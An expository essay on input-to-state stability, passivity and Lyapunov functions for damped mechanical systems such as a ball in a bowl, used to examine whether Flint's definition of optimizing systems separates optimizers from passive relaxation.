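# Damped passive systems, input-to-state stability, and what separates an optimizer from passive relaxation

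## The ball in the bowl and the claim that it optimizes

Control theory is the branch of mathematics and engineering that studies how systems respond to outside influences and how to build systems that respond well. One of its oldest questions is whether a system is stable, meaning that it returns to rest after something pushes it away. Many systems, such as a ball in a bowl, a pendulum in air, and a car body on its springs and shock absorbers, return to rest without a controller. They are damped, meaning that friction drains energy from their motion, and passive, meaning roughly that nobody can draw more energy out of them than they held at the start plus what they have received since.

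The same systems turn up in philosophy and in agent foundations, a research field that tries to define agents and optimizers mathematically. Loosely, an optimizer is something that brings about a particular outcome from many starting points and in spite of interference. A ball in a bowl fits this description, since it settles at the bottom wherever it starts and returns there if someone knocks it up the side. Yet the ball doesn't sense, compute or want anything. It may be a weak optimizer, or the loose description may leave something out. Deciding between these first requires a precise version of "in spite of interference", and one such version is input-to-state stability (ISS), from control theory.

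### Equilibrium, basin and energy

The state of a system is whatever one needs to know about it now in order to work out its future, given the forces still to come. For a rolling ball that means position and velocity. A simpler ball will do for the moment. Suppose that the ball is so light, and the liquid in the bowl so thick, that friction swamps inertia: the ball moves only while a force acts on it and stops as soon as the force stops. Its position x, in metres from the bottom, is then the whole state. Viscous friction resists the motion with a force c times the velocity, the slope of the bowl pushes the ball back with a force kx, and the balance of forces is

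c x' = −kx + d

where x' is the velocity and d is the disturbance, an outside force that may vary and may last as long as it likes. With c = 1 N·s/m and k = 4 N/m this becomes x' = −4x + d. (A ball of 1 kg with the same friction and the same bowl would overshoot the bottom and swing to and fro before settling, so the light ball is a separate example and not an approximation to the heavy one.)

An equilibrium is a state in which the system stays if nothing disturbs it. With d = 0 the velocity is −4x, which is zero only at x = 0, so the bottom of the bowl is the only equilibrium. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to it. The basin here includes every starting point because the sides of this idealized bowl rise forever, while the basin of a real bowl ends at the rim.

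One can prove without solving the equation that the ball returns. The method, which goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is to find a quantity, now called a Lyapunov function, that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, grows without limit as one goes further out, and always falls while the system moves undisturbed. Here the potential energy V = ½kx² = 2x² joules has these properties. Its rate of change is 4x times x', which is −16x² when d = 0. This is negative everywhere except at the bottom, so the energy keeps falling and can't level off anywhere else. The equation is also easy to solve here. The solution is x(t) = x(0) exp(−4t), so after one second less than 2% of the original distance remains.

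### Flint's optimizing systems

In 2020 Alex Flint proposed a definition of optimization that the ball satisfies. Under this definition, an optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations (the target configuration set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), and it still tends towards the same target if something perturbs it on the way. The definition applies to the whole physical system and does not require dividing it into an agent and a thing that the agent improves.

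The motivating example is a computer program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts from a guess and repeatedly moves the guess a little way down the slope of the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. With a guess of 1 and a step size of 0.05, the next estimates are 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, approaching 1.414. Flint points out that the program still reaches the right answer if someone overwrites the estimate while it is running. If someone changes the estimate to 2 halfway through, the next step gives 1.2, and the estimates then approach 1.414 again. Most programs would break or give a wrong answer if someone changed a central variable mid-run.

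(Flint takes the basin here to be every number that the variable can hold, which is too generous. From a small negative guess the program goes to −1.414, and from a guess of 4, with the same step size, it jumps to −7.2, then to about 65, and never comes back. Basins are easy to overestimate.)

The light ball does the same thing as this program. Its undisturbed velocity is −kx/c, and kx is the slope of its energy curve ½kx², so the ball moves downhill at a speed proportional to the steepness, which is gradient descent in continuous time. Anyone who says the program optimizes because of how its estimate moves will find it hard to deny that the ball optimizes too.

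Flint accepts the claim that the ball optimizes, and uses a ball in a valley as a worked example. The basin is the set of places in the valley where the ball could start, and the target is the bottom. The ball still reaches the bottom if somebody changes its position or velocity along the way, but it would not roll down if it were reshaped into a cube. Flint therefore credits the ball with a "weak degree of optimization" and puts it near the low end of a continuous scale, on which a system ranks higher the more kinds of perturbation it can absorb and the larger they are. The same valley with a robot that lifts the ball over barriers ranks higher.

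Some systems fall outside the definition. A satellite that is nudged enters a new orbit and does not tend to return to the old one. Moving one billiard ball while the others are rolling changes the arrangement in which the balls come to rest. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not return molecules that escape, so the basin is no larger than the target. Daniel Filan used the bottle cap to challenge earlier definitions under which it seemed to be an optimizer.

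### Attractors and metal bars

Readers who commented on the proposal liked it and found it very broad. One reviewer argued that it restates the standard notion of an attractor, a set of states towards which a system evolves from a range of starting conditions, and that the clause about perturbations adds nothing. A perturbation moves the system to another state. If that state is still inside the basin, the system goes to the target from there, by definition. If it is outside, the definition doesn't guarantee that the system will reach the target. Flint had already said that optimizing systems are dynamical systems with one or more attractors, so the dispute is mainly about whether systems with attractors should be called optimizing.

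Another commenter asked about an insulated metal bar that is heated at one end and then left alone. Its temperature evens out, whatever the initial pattern of hot and cold. The target set, a uniform temperature, looks tiny beside the basin, which is every temperature distribution that does not vaporize the bar. If we treat the bar as two halves at different temperatures, heat flows between them at a rate proportional to the temperature difference D, so D' = −aD for some positive constant a. The undisturbed ball follows the same equation, with distance in place of temperature difference.

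Flint had a reply to a similar case, a hot rock cooling in air. In nearly all arrangements of the individual molecules, the rock and the air are at about the same temperature. The target therefore fills almost the whole space of configurations and is not small relative to the basin, so the rock does not qualify as an optimizer. The same argument would exclude the bar, but a further comment pointed out that it also excludes the ball. Friction turns the ball's energy into heat, and there are vastly more ways to spread a given amount of energy among the molecules of the ball and bowl than to hold the ball up on the slope. Nearly all molecular arrangements therefore have the ball at rest in a slightly warmer bowl.

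*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) treats optimization as a reduction in entropy, meaning uncertainty about which configuration a system occupies. A strong chess player, for example, steers many different mid-game positions into the few in which the opponent's king has no escape. This reduction cannot be global, because of the second law of thermodynamics and because the laws of physics are reversible. Reversible laws never merge two detailed states into one, so the number of possible states does not fall. Any narrowing happens in the variables someone has chosen to track, and the lost variety goes elsewhere, usually into heat. The ball's position and the temperature difference in the bar both narrow in this way, so there seems to be no consistent way to measure the reduction that counts the ball as an optimizer but excludes the bar.

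The freedom to choose variables is a further problem. One commenter noted that one can make the basin as large as one likes, without enlarging the target, by adding idle variables that the dynamics reset to zero. The billiard table raises a milder version of the problem. Flint had excluded it because a nudge changes the final arrangement of the balls. A commenter pointed out that the nudge makes no difference if the target is "all the balls at rest" in any arrangement, and Flint agreed that the table qualifies in that sense.

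None of this refutes Flint, who was not offering a test for agency. When someone raised the case of a black hole swallowing a galaxy, Flint answered that it too counts as an optimizing system, and that the definition is therefore not yet a good account of what an agent is. The objections do show that a system needs little to converge from a wide basin, since friction produces such convergence almost everywhere.

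### A shove and a steady wind

The redundancy objection is incomplete because it assumes that every perturbation is a one-off displacement, which changes the system's state and then leaves the system alone. The reviewer is right about such displacements, and they make up most of the perturbations that Flint's systems survive. For example, somebody moves the ball, overwrites the estimate, takes down a wall of a half-built house overnight, or cuts a branch off a tree.

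A wind, by contrast, changes the equation of motion for as long as it blows, and knowing the basin of the undisturbed system is not by itself enough to predict where the system will go during that time. A 10 N push lasting a tenth of a second moves the light ball about 0.82 m up the side from the bottom of the bowl, and a second after the push ends the ball is within 2 cm of the bottom. If the same push continues, the ball climbs to 2.5 m and stays there, neither returning to the bottom nor running away.

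So "continues despite perturbations" can add something to "attractor", provided that the perturbations are allowed to last. This requirement rules out some damped systems that return from every displacement but drift away without limit under a modest steady force. Even the ball does not reach its target under a lasting disturbance, so the requirement has to be that the system ends up close to the target when the disturbance is small.

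### Input-to-state stability

Eduardo Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* starts from two properties an engineer would want together. A small input should eventually produce only a small departure from equilibrium, and the state should not make large excursions along the way. Input-to-state stability (ISS) combines these requirements by bounding the distance from equilibrium by the sum of two terms.

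One term accounts for the starting point. It grows with the distance at which the system starts, is zero for a start at the equilibrium itself, and shrinks to nothing as time passes. This is the decay term. The other accounts for the disturbance and depends only on the largest size that the disturbance has reached so far. It is zero when there is no disturbance, increases continuously with that peak size, and has no upper limit. This is the gain term, and the function that turns the peak disturbance into a distance is the gain. Control theorists write β for the decay function and γ for the gain, call both of them comparison functions, and say that a system is input-to-state stable if

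|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|d|)

for every starting state, every bounded disturbance and every later time t. Here |x| is the distance from the equilibrium and sup|d| is the peak size of the disturbance up to time t. One pair β and γ has to serve for all starting states and all disturbances together. A bound that someone had to work out afresh for each new wind would not do.

When d = 0, the gain term is zero, so the undisturbed system returns from every displacement. Over time the decay term goes to zero, leaving a bound on the final error that doesn't depend on where the system began. Sontag and Wang proved the converse, which Sontag calls the superposition principle for ISS. If the undisturbed system is stable, and some gain bounds the final error for all starting points and disturbances, then the system is input-to-state stable.

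For the light ball all of this comes out by hand. Write the equation as x' + 4x = d and multiply both sides by exp(4t). The left side is then the derivative of x exp(4t), and integrating from 0 to t gives

x(t) = x(0) exp(−4t) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(−4(t − s)) d(s) ds

The first piece is the old displacement dying away. The integral adds up all the pushes since the start, each with a weight that fades with its age, so that a push from one second ago counts for under 2% of its original effect. No push is larger than sup|d|, and the weights add up to (1 − exp(−4t))/4, which is always less than ¼. Hence

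|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)| exp(−4t) + sup|d|/4

The decay function is r exp(−4t) for a start at distance r. The gain is r/4 for a disturbance of peak size r, or a quarter of a metre of final error per newton, which equals 1/k.

If the ball starts 3 m up the side in a steady 2 N wind that pushes it outward, its position in metres after t seconds is 0.5 + 2.5 exp(−4t). After one second it is at 0.546 m, and the bound allows 0.555 m. The position and the bound both approach 0.5 m, so no smaller gain would be correct. The bound is looser for a disturbance that keeps changing direction. If the force is 2 sin(4t) N, the ball settles into an oscillation of about 0.35 m either way, because the wind reverses before the ball can reach 0.5 m.

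The argument can also be made in terms of energy. With the wind blowing, the energy V = 2x² changes at the rate −16x² + 4xd, which is at most −8x² + ½d². The first term of this bound is a loss that grows without limit with distance from the bottom, and the second limits the gain to an amount set by the disturbance. A function of the state with this kind of bound is an ISS-Lyapunov function. Sontag and Wang proved that a system is input-to-state stable if and only if it has one, so finding one proves input-to-state stability even when nobody can solve the system's equations.

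The definition allows general functions, even though the ball needs only the constants 4 and ¼, because Sontag starts from the principle that stability should not depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose we record the cube of the ball's position, z = x³. The final error in z is at most sup|d|³/64, and no constant multiple of sup|d| bounds that for winds of every strength. Under a definition that allowed only constants, the same ball would therefore be stable in x but unstable in z.

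### How little the bound promises

The drawback of this generality is that ISS requires a gain to exist but doesn't limit its size. If the bowl is so shallow that k is 0.001 N/m, a steady force of one newton carries the ball a kilometre from the bottom. The system is still input-to-state stable, with a gain of 1,000 metres per newton.

ISS also does not guarantee that the error goes away. Under the 2 N wind, the ball comes to rest half a metre off, where the slope of the bowl balances the wind. It stays there for as long as the wind blows, because nothing in the system builds up over time to push it back.

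"Error" may not be the right word. With the wind on, x = 0.5 m is an equilibrium, and the ball returns to it after a shove as reliably as it returned to x = 0 in still air. The bottom of the bowl is called the "target" because someone chose to measure from there. An ISS estimate bounds the distance from that chosen point, so it cannot be evidence that the system has a goal there.

The bound also gives no information about mechanism. Suppose an engineer removes the bowl, leaves the ball in its thick liquid on a flat table, and installs a position sensor and a motor that together push the ball towards a mark with 4 N for every metre of distance. If the sensor and motor act without delay, the position still obeys x' = −4x + d, with the same decay and gain. Many people would say that this second arrangement is trying to keep the ball at the mark, but few would say that of the bowl. If they are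 right, we need some criterion besides robustness against disturbances to pick out the optimizers, because the two systems are equally robust.

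## Why friction and an unbounded restoring force give input-to-state stability

The light ball in thick liquid was an easy case, because its potential energy falls at every moment of its undisturbed motion. Most things that settle have inertia as well as friction, and they settle less directly. A 1 kg ball in the same bowl, with the same friction, rolls through the bottom, climbs the far side, stops for an instant and rolls back. Its state consists of two numbers, the position x and the velocity v, which obey

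x' = v

m v' = −cv − U'(x) + d

U(x) is the potential energy at position x and U'(x) is its slope, so the bowl pushes the ball with a force −U'(x). In the standard bowl, U(x) = ½kx², with c = 1 N·s/m and k = 4 N/m as before.

This ball is input-to-state stable too, and the proof relies only on friction and a bowl that gets steeper without limit. The obvious argument from energy doesn't prove this stability.

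### Energy, storage and supply

The total energy of the ball is E = ½mv² + U(x). Its rate of change is mvv' + U'(x)v, and substituting the equation of motion gives

E' = vd − cv²

The disturbance delivers power vd, its force times the ball's velocity, and friction turns energy into heat at the rate cv². Friction never returns energy to the ball, so the ball's energy can't rise faster than the disturbance supplies it.

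Willems (2007), in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, generalizes this bookkeeping, restating a theory that he first published in 1972. The theory applies to any system with an input u, an output y and a state. One chooses a supply rate s(u, y), the rate at which some quantity of interest flows into the system. A storage function S is then a function of the state for which

S(state at t₂) − S(state at t₁) ≤ ∫ s(u, y) dt, integrated from t₁ to t₂

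whatever the input and whichever two times one picks. This is the dissipation inequality: the system never stores more than it receives, and it dissipates the difference. Willems calls a system dissipative with respect to s if it has a storage function that is never negative.

He describes requiring the function to be non-negative as partly a matter of taste, but one of his examples shows why it matters. In a circuit of resistors, a coil and a capacitor, the energy in the coil and capacitor is a storage function for the electrical power flowing in. If the capacitance or inductance is negative (amplifiers can imitate this), the resistors still dissipate energy and the inequality still holds, but the stored energy has no lower bound and the circuit is unstable.

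The supply need not be energy either. Willems also treats a heated metal bar, which without heating is the insulated bar that commenters raised against Flint's definition. The insulated bar's total heat never changes, so it is a quantity that never increases, but it can't be used to show whether the temperature evens out. The negative of the bar's entropy falls as long as the temperature is uneven, and this can be used to prove that the bar approaches a uniform temperature. The heavy ball raises the same difficulty of finding a quantity that can be used to prove convergence.

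*Dissipative Systems Theory* (van der Schaft, 2017) defines a system as passive if it is dissipative with input times output as the supply rate. The system is lossless if the dissipation inequality holds with equality, and output strictly passive if the inequality still holds after subtracting some positive multiple of the squared output from the supply rate. For the ball, the input is the force d and the output is the velocity v, and together they form a port through which the ball exchanges energy with its surroundings. Since E' = vd − cv², the ball is output strictly passive with friction (c > 0) and lossless without it (c = 0).

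### The supply rate behind ISS

Input-to-state stability is a dissipation inequality as well. Every ISS system has an ISS-Lyapunov function V, which satisfies, with r for the distance of the whole state from equilibrium,

V' ≤ γ(|d|) − α(r)

where γ and α are zero at zero and grow without limit. Sontag points out that this is Willems' inequality with γ(|d|) − α(r) as the supply rate. A passive system and an ISS system are therefore both dissipative, and calling a system dissipative says little until one names the supply rate.

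If the surroundings always push the ball in its direction of motion with a force of one newton, the mechanical supply rate vd, which is the power they deliver, grows without limit as the ball speeds up. For the same disturbance, the ISS supply rate can't exceed γ(1), and it becomes negative once the state is far enough from the origin. ISS therefore limits the effect that a disturbance of a given size can have on the state, whereas passivity limits only how much energy the system can return to its surroundings.

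Neither property implies the other. Passivity depends on which output is paired with the force, while ISS does not involve an output. If the force is paired with the ball's position instead of its velocity, and oscillates faster than 2 radians per second, the ball's displacement is mostly opposite to the force, so force times position is negative on average. No finite store could supply that outflow indefinitely, so the damped ball is not passive with this output, though it is still input-to-state stable. There are also passive systems that are not ISS.

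### A swing and a puck

Without friction, a 1 kg ball in the standard bowl swings at 2 radians per second whatever the size of its swing, so a force of cos(2t) newtons always matches its frequency. If the ball starts at rest at the bottom, its position under this force is (t/4) sin(2t) metres. Its swings grow by a quarter of a metre every second and reach about 15 m after a minute, when the ball holds about 450 J. All of that energy came in through the port, as passivity requires. The swings keep growing, so the final error has no bound even though the force never exceeds one newton.

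The frictionless ball would not be ISS even in still air, because nothing would serve as the decay term. *Asymptotic behavior for a class of damped second-order gradient systems* (Isneri, Santiago and da Silva, 2025) notes that without friction every motion in such a bowl stays bounded but none converges to the bottom.

A puck on frictionless ice fails more simply. With velocity as the state, mv' = d, so the puck is an integrator, a system whose state is the running total of its input. Its kinetic energy ½mv² changes at exactly the rate vd, so it is lossless. A constant push of one newton on a 1 kg puck adds a metre per second to its speed every second. A capacitor is also an integrator, with current as input and voltage as output, so a constant current keeps raising its voltage until the capacitor breaks down. Friction would cap the puck's speed, but a steady force d would still carry it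 across the ice at d/c metres per second, so friction without a restoring force is not enough to hold a position.

### The top of the swing

With friction back in place, the ball loses energy at the rate cv² and has a bowl to return to, but E itself still fails as an ISS-Lyapunov function. Suppose the ball has just come to rest 3 m up the side, with no wind. It has 18 J of energy, but its velocity and the disturbance are both zero, so E' is zero. The ISS inequality requires E' to be negative in this state, because the ball is 3 m from equilibrium. E' is zero only for an instant, but the inequality has to hold in every state the ball can occupy.

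Without a disturbance, a standard argument resolves the difficulty. The ball can't stay at rest on a slope, so it moves again and loses more energy. This is enough to prove, by LaSalle's invariance principle, that the ball ends up at the bottom. The proof doesn't cover a disturbed ball, and it gives neither a rate of return nor a gain.

The energy inequality is correct, but on its own it gives no useful long-run bound. Friction limits the net power, since vd − cv² is largest when v = d/2c, where it equals d²/4c. A steady 2 N force can therefore raise the ball's energy by at most 1 J per second. But the inequality permits that increase in every second, so after an hour it allows 3,600 J, enough to hold the ball 42 m up the side. The real ball comes to rest at 0.5 m with half a joule of energy.

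### A mixed term repairs the energy

The energy has no term that falls while the ball is momentarily at rest. Position times momentum, mxv, does fall then. It is zero at the turning point, but the slope is already accelerating the ball inwards, so it changes at a rate of x times the force, −xU'(x). This rate is negative whenever the force points to the bottom.

So take a small positive constant ε and define

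V = ½mv² + U(x) + εmxv + ½εcx²

The last term is there to cancel an unwanted product. Differentiating one term at a time, and replacing mv' by −cv − U'(x) + d wherever it appears, gives

- for ½mv²: −cv² − vU'(x) + vd
- for U(x): vU'(x)
- for εmxv: εmv² − εcxv − εxU'(x) + εxd
- for ½εcx²: εcxv

The terms in vU'(x) cancel, as they do in the ordinary energy balance, and so do the terms in εcxv. What remains is

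V' = −(c − εm)v² − εxU'(x) + (v + εx)d

The ball now loses V through its position as well as its velocity. The price is that the coefficient of v² has shrunk from c to c − εm, so ε must be less than c/m. The same condition keeps V positive, because one can rewrite it as

V = ½m(v + εx)² + ½ε(c − εm)x² + U(x)

and with ε between 0 and c/m none of these terms is negative.

In the standard bowl with ε = ½, V = ½v² + 2x² + ½xv + ¼x². At the turning point 3 m up the side, V is 20.25 J and is falling at 18 J per second, while E isn't falling.

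Isneri and colleagues studied the undisturbed ball with m = 1 and used twice this V, with ε = c/2. They remark that the ordinary energy is a Lyapunov function but not a strict one, because it never rises but does not always fall, and that the repaired function "no longer has a direct mechanical interpretation". They use the repaired function to prove that the ball returns for every positive amount of friction, and does so exponentially fast if the bowl is roughly parabolic near the bottom. The exponential rate goes to zero as the friction does.

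It remains to deal with the disturbance. Assume that the force of the bowl always points to the bottom, so that xU'(x) is positive except at x = 0. The product vd is at most ½(c − εm)v² + d²/(2(c − εm)), by completing the square, so half of the friction term pays for it and leaves a remainder that depends only on d. For the product εxd one has to compare the wind with the slope. The two position terms together are at most

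−ε|x| (|U'(x)| − |d|)

If |U'(x)| grows without bound in both directions, then for any size of disturbance there is a distance R beyond which the slope force is at least twice as strong as the wind. Beyond R, half of the slope term covers the disturbance. Within R, the disturbance contributes at most εR|d|. Hence everywhere

V' ≤ −½(c − εm)v² − ½ε|x||U'(x)| + d²/(2(c − εm)) + εR|d|

The two losses grow without limit as the state moves away from equilibrium, while the two gains depend only on the size of the disturbance and shrink to zero as it does. A function that changes in this way is an ISS-Lyapunov function, so the ball is input-to-state stable. This holds even if the bowl is not parabolic or symmetric.

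The requirement on the slope can't be relaxed. If the bowl gets no steeper than 5 N in some direction, a steady push of 6 N drives the ball out for good. If the slope rises and falls, dipping back to 5 N at ever greater distances, a push slightly above 5 N either drives the ball out for good or lets it come to rest arbitrarily far out, at a place that depends on where it started. For a ball with viscous friction and a force that always points to the bottom, ISS therefore holds exactly when that force grows without bound. For convergence in still air, it is enough that the potential energy grows without bound, even if the slope levels off.

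V is not a storage function for the mechanical supply rate. When the ball is at rest on the right and gets a strong push to the right, the power vd is zero but V rises. V proves that the ball is ISS but not that it is passive, whereas the energy E proves only that it is passive.

### How far one newton moves the ball

For the standard ball, ε = ½ gives V' ≤ −0.4V + d², so V eventually falls to at most about 2.5 sup|d|². Since V ≥ 2.125x², the final error is at most about 1.08 m per newton. This bound is valid but not tight, and solving the equation gives the true values.

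A steady push moves the heavy ball to the same resting point as the light one, 0.25 m out per newton, but the heavy ball also resonates. A sinusoidal force with an amplitude of one newton at 1.87 radians per second, slightly below the natural frequency, makes it swing about 0.52 m to either side. With m = 1, this amplitude is 1/(c√(k − c²/4)) metres.

The worst force pushes at full strength in the direction of motion and reverses each time the ball turns round, whereas a sinusoid is at full strength only at its peaks. While the worst force pushes to the right, the ball swings about a point 0.25 m to the right of the bottom, and friction shrinks each half-swing about that point to 0.444 of its size. If the swings have settled to an amplitude A, a ball starting from −A is A + 0.25 away from that point and turns round at 0.25 + 0.444(A + 0.25). Setting this equal to A gives A = 0.65 m. From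 a start at rest at the bottom, successive turning points are 0.36, 0.52, 0.59 and 0.62 m out on alternate sides.

Ghisi, Giraudo and colleagues (2020) give the same value as a formula in *Sharp ultimate velocity bounds for the general solution*. For m = 1 and c less than 2√k, the largest final error that any bounded force can cause is (1/k) coth(πc / (2√(4k − c²))) metres per newton, where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. They also prove that allowing only periodic forces, or only smooth ones, doesn't lower such a worst-case constant. If c is at least 2√k, the undisturbed ball no longer oscillates, and no bounded force causes a larger final error than a steady force of the same maximum size.

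| Friction c (N·s/m) | Steady push (m/N) | Worst sinusoidal push (m/N) | Worst bounded push (m/N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 6.4 |

The error under a steady push depends only on the bowl, not on friction. But friction limits the error a well-timed push can cause, and when friction is weak, the worst error is roughly proportional to 1/c. Any positive friction is enough for ISS, but a ball with c = 0.001 has a worst error of more than 600 m per newton.

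For bowls that aren't parabolic an exact value is harder to get. Ghisi and colleagues report two bounds that cover every bowl whose restoring force gains at least k newtons for each further metre. An older one, by W. S. Loud, comes to 2.25 m per newton for c = 1 and k = 4. A later one, from energy estimates, comes to 1 m per newton, and with it goes a bound of 2.5 m/s per newton on the final velocity. (ISS concerns the whole state, so it has to limit the velocity too.)

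### Detectability, and robot arms

Finding a mixed term takes some ingenuity, and for a complicated machine one would rather keep the energy as it is. In 1999 David Angeli gave a condition that allows this, in *Input-to-state stability of PD-controlled robotic systems*. Suppose that some function V of the state satisfies

V' ≤ −α(|y|) + σ(|d|)

where y is an output, so that the guaranteed loss depends on the output alone and may vanish in states far from equilibrium. The system is still ISS if it is also detectable in a sense due to Sontag and Wang, called input-output-to-state stability. This means that the distance from equilibrium is at most a decaying term, plus a gain on the peak disturbance, plus a gain on the peak output. When the disturbance and the output are both small, the state can't remain large.

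With y = v, the ball's ordinary energy satisfies the inequality, since E' ≤ −½cv² + d²/2c. Detectability comes from the bowl. If the ball stayed far up the side, the slope would overpower both friction and the wind and keep accelerating the ball inwards, and its velocity could not stay small. The puck on the ice fails this test. It can sit motionless anywhere, and nothing about its velocity or the force on it gives away how far it is from the mark. Friction thus supplies the inequality and the restoring force supplies the detectability, which makes the division of labour between them clearer than the mixed-term proof does. (A weaker form of detectability, Sontag reports, goes with integral input-to-state stability, a weaker property that bounds the state by the accumulated disturbance.)

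Angeli illustrated the condition with robot arms under proportional-derivative (PD) control, in which motors imitate a spring and a damper at each joint. In *Arbitrarily small damping allows global output feedback tracking* (2008), Nunes, Hsu and Lizarralde proved ISS for arms with rotating joints more explicitly, using a mixed term. Their controller measures only joint positions and estimates the velocities with a filter. The joints must have viscous friction of their own, but any positive amount is enough.

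The simple product of position and momentum doesn't work for such an arm, because the arm's inertia changes with its posture and differentiating the product produces terms proportional to distance times velocity squared. Far enough from the target, these terms would exceed any loss from friction, which is proportional to velocity squared alone. Nunes and colleagues therefore divide the mixed term by √(1 + q²), where q is the distance of the joints from their target, so that these terms stop growing with distance. The guaranteed loss then increases only about as fast as the distance from equilibrium, instead of as its square, but it still grows without limit, which is enough for ISS. As with the ball, weaker friction requires a smaller ε, and the allowance for the disturbance grows in inverse proportion to the friction. Nunes and colleagues add that ISS still holds if the resistance grows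 with the square of the speed, as water drag does on an underwater vehicle.

### Strings, beams and power grids

Recent work extends these ideas to systems such as a vibrating string, whose state is a whole curve instead of a few numbers. *Strict Lyapunov function for the one-dimensional linear wave equation* (2026) deals with a string that has fixed ends and friction along only part of its length. Its energy stops falling whenever the part with friction is momentarily at rest, however fast the other part is moving. As before, the remedy is to add terms to the energy so that the sum always falls, which control theorists call strictification. Known methods supply these terms when the friction acts at an end of the string. Friction along the string adds a term to the equations that those methods can't handle, so this case needed a new construction.

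Much of this work uses port-Hamiltonian models, which describe a physical system by its energy function (the Hamiltonian), the routes by which its parts exchange energy, the places where it loses energy, and its ports. This form makes passivity obvious. *Port-Hamiltonian Control and Structure-Preserving Algorithm for Grid-Forming SVGs* (2026), on power-electronic devices that support the voltage of a grid, defines a port-Hamiltonian system as ISS if the Hamiltonian H satisfies H' ≤ −αH + β|d|² for some positive constants α and β. The influence of the starting energy then dies away exponentially, and what remains is at most β/α times the squared peak disturbance. But this definition is stricter than Sontag's. The damped ball doesn't meet it with its mechanical energy as H, because H' is zero at the top of a swing, where the inequality requires it to be negative if there is no disturbance.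 The ball does meet it with V in place of H, with α = 0.4 and β = 1. A designer who is free to choose the control law can make H itself satisfy the inequality, but this isn't possible for the ball because its friction is fixed.

In *Input-to-state stability of second-order port-Hamiltonian systems under nonlinear dynamic boundary feedback*, Elghazi, Jacob and Prieur (2026) study a flexible beam joined at its boundary to a device with a nonlinear spring and damper, with disturbances acting where the two meet. The connection transfers energy without creating any, so the combined system is passive. The energy balance alone gives a bound that grows exponentially with time. This bound shows that the motion can't become infinite in a finite time, but not that it stays bounded in the long run. Under further conditions, they prove that the combined system is ISS in the usual sense, with a uniform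 bound. Such results already existed for the wave equation and the Timoshenko beam model, and the new theorem extends them to the class that includes the Euler–Bernoulli beam model.

Sontag and Wang proved that every ISS system with finitely many state variables has an ISS-Lyapunov function. Their proof uses a margin that every such system has. If the disturbance always stays below a certain function of the current distance from equilibrium, the state still returns to equilibrium, and an older theorem then guarantees a single Lyapunov function that works for all such disturbances. The standard ball has a margin of at least 0.9 N per metre, so it returns to equilibrium even in a wind whose force reaches 0.9 N for every metre of displacement, whatever the direction and timing of the gusts. *Converse Lyapunov theorem for input-to-state stability of infinite-dimensional systems* (2026) takes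 the same approach for systems whose state may be a whole curve or field, such as strings and beams. As a step towards the Lyapunov function, it considers only inputs that the trajectory dominates in this way.

Elghazi and colleagues also remark that their spring-and-damper device may be an intrinsic part of the structure, such as a weight at the tip of the beam with a spring attached, or a controller that an engineer has added to suppress vibration. The equations are the same either way, as with the bowl and the motor with its sensor.

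## Damped passive systems that bounded disturbances can drive away

A damped passive system is not always input-to-state stable. Friction removes energy and a passive system cannot produce any, but this does not guarantee that a bounded disturbance has a bounded effect. The proof for the ball also used the facts that the bowl's force grows without limit with distance and that viscous friction grows without limit with speed. If a system lacks even one of these properties, a bounded disturbance can make its state grow without limit. The same can happen in a machine whose moving parts all have viscous friction, if the parts interact in certain ways.

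### How steep a real bowl can get

In the standard bowl, the restoring force grows by 4 N for every metre of displacement, but in a real bowl it can't keep growing indefinitely. Only gravity pulls the ball back, and its pull along the surface is mg sin θ, where θ is the angle between the surface and the horizontal. However high the wall, this pull never exceeds the ball's weight mg, which is 9.8 N for a mass of 1 kg.

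If we measure x along the surface and want a restoring force of exactly kx, the slope angle θ must satisfy sin θ = kx/(mg). The resulting curve is part of a cycloid, the path of a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. Its wall becomes vertical at x = mg/k = 2.45 m, about 1.2 m above the bottom, and no shape can extend the force law beyond that point. The light ball that came to rest at 2.5 m under a steady 10 N push would have gone over the edge of a real bowl of this shape.

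A push of 10 N along the surface exceeds the ball's weight, so it carries the ball up the vertical wall, however high the wall is. With c = 1, the ball ends up climbing at a steady 0.2 m/s. The ball is still passive, and in still air it would return from any height.

A horizontal wind of force F, by contrast, pushes the ball up a slope of angle θ with only F cos θ, which shrinks as the wall steepens because more of the force presses the ball into the wall. The push up the slope balances gravity when tan θ = F/(mg), that is, when the slope equals the ratio of the wind's force to the ball's weight. The slope of a parabolic bowl grows in proportion to the horizontal distance from the bottom, so the ball always has a balance point. If the potential energy is ½kx², where x is now the horizontal distance, that point is x = F/k, the same quarter of a metre per newton as in the idealized bowl.

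The earlier proof with the mixed term still works when mg sin θ − F cos θ replaces the slope force minus the wind. A ball that keeps contact with a parabolic bowl is therefore input-to-state stable against horizontal winds, steady or gusting. A funnel with straight sides at 45° holds the ball only against winds whose force is less than mg.

So the same ball, in the same bowl with the same friction, is ISS for forces in one direction but not for equally strong forces in another. Saying that it reaches the bottom in spite of interference is incomplete without specifying which interference. This complicates Flint's scale, which ranks systems by the perturbations they can absorb. One bowl may keep the ball in under any horizontal wind but lose it to a 10 N push along the surface, while a funnel-shaped bowl with a padded lip may do worse against wind but better against some other disturbance.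 The definition doesn't specify how to weigh these disturbances against each other.

### The rim

Real bowls also have a finite width. For the light ball with c = 1, we can model such a bowl with a restoring force of 4x − (4/9)x³ newtons. Near the bottom, this force is close to the standard 4x. It peaks at 4.6 N about 1.7 m from the center and falls to zero at the rim, 3 m out. Beyond the rim, the ground slopes away.

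This bowl can't be ISS as defined so far, because the definition covers every starting point. Colonius and Kliemann, in *Attractors, Input-to-State Stability, and Control Sets*, use a local version in which the bound has to hold only for starting states in some neighbourhood of the target and disturbances within a limited range. If the disturbance never exceeds 3 N, a ball that starts within 2.51 m of the bottom of this bowl ends up within 0.81 m of it. A ball released between 2.51 m and the rim would roll back to the bottom in still air, but a steady outward push of 3 N pushes it over the rim.

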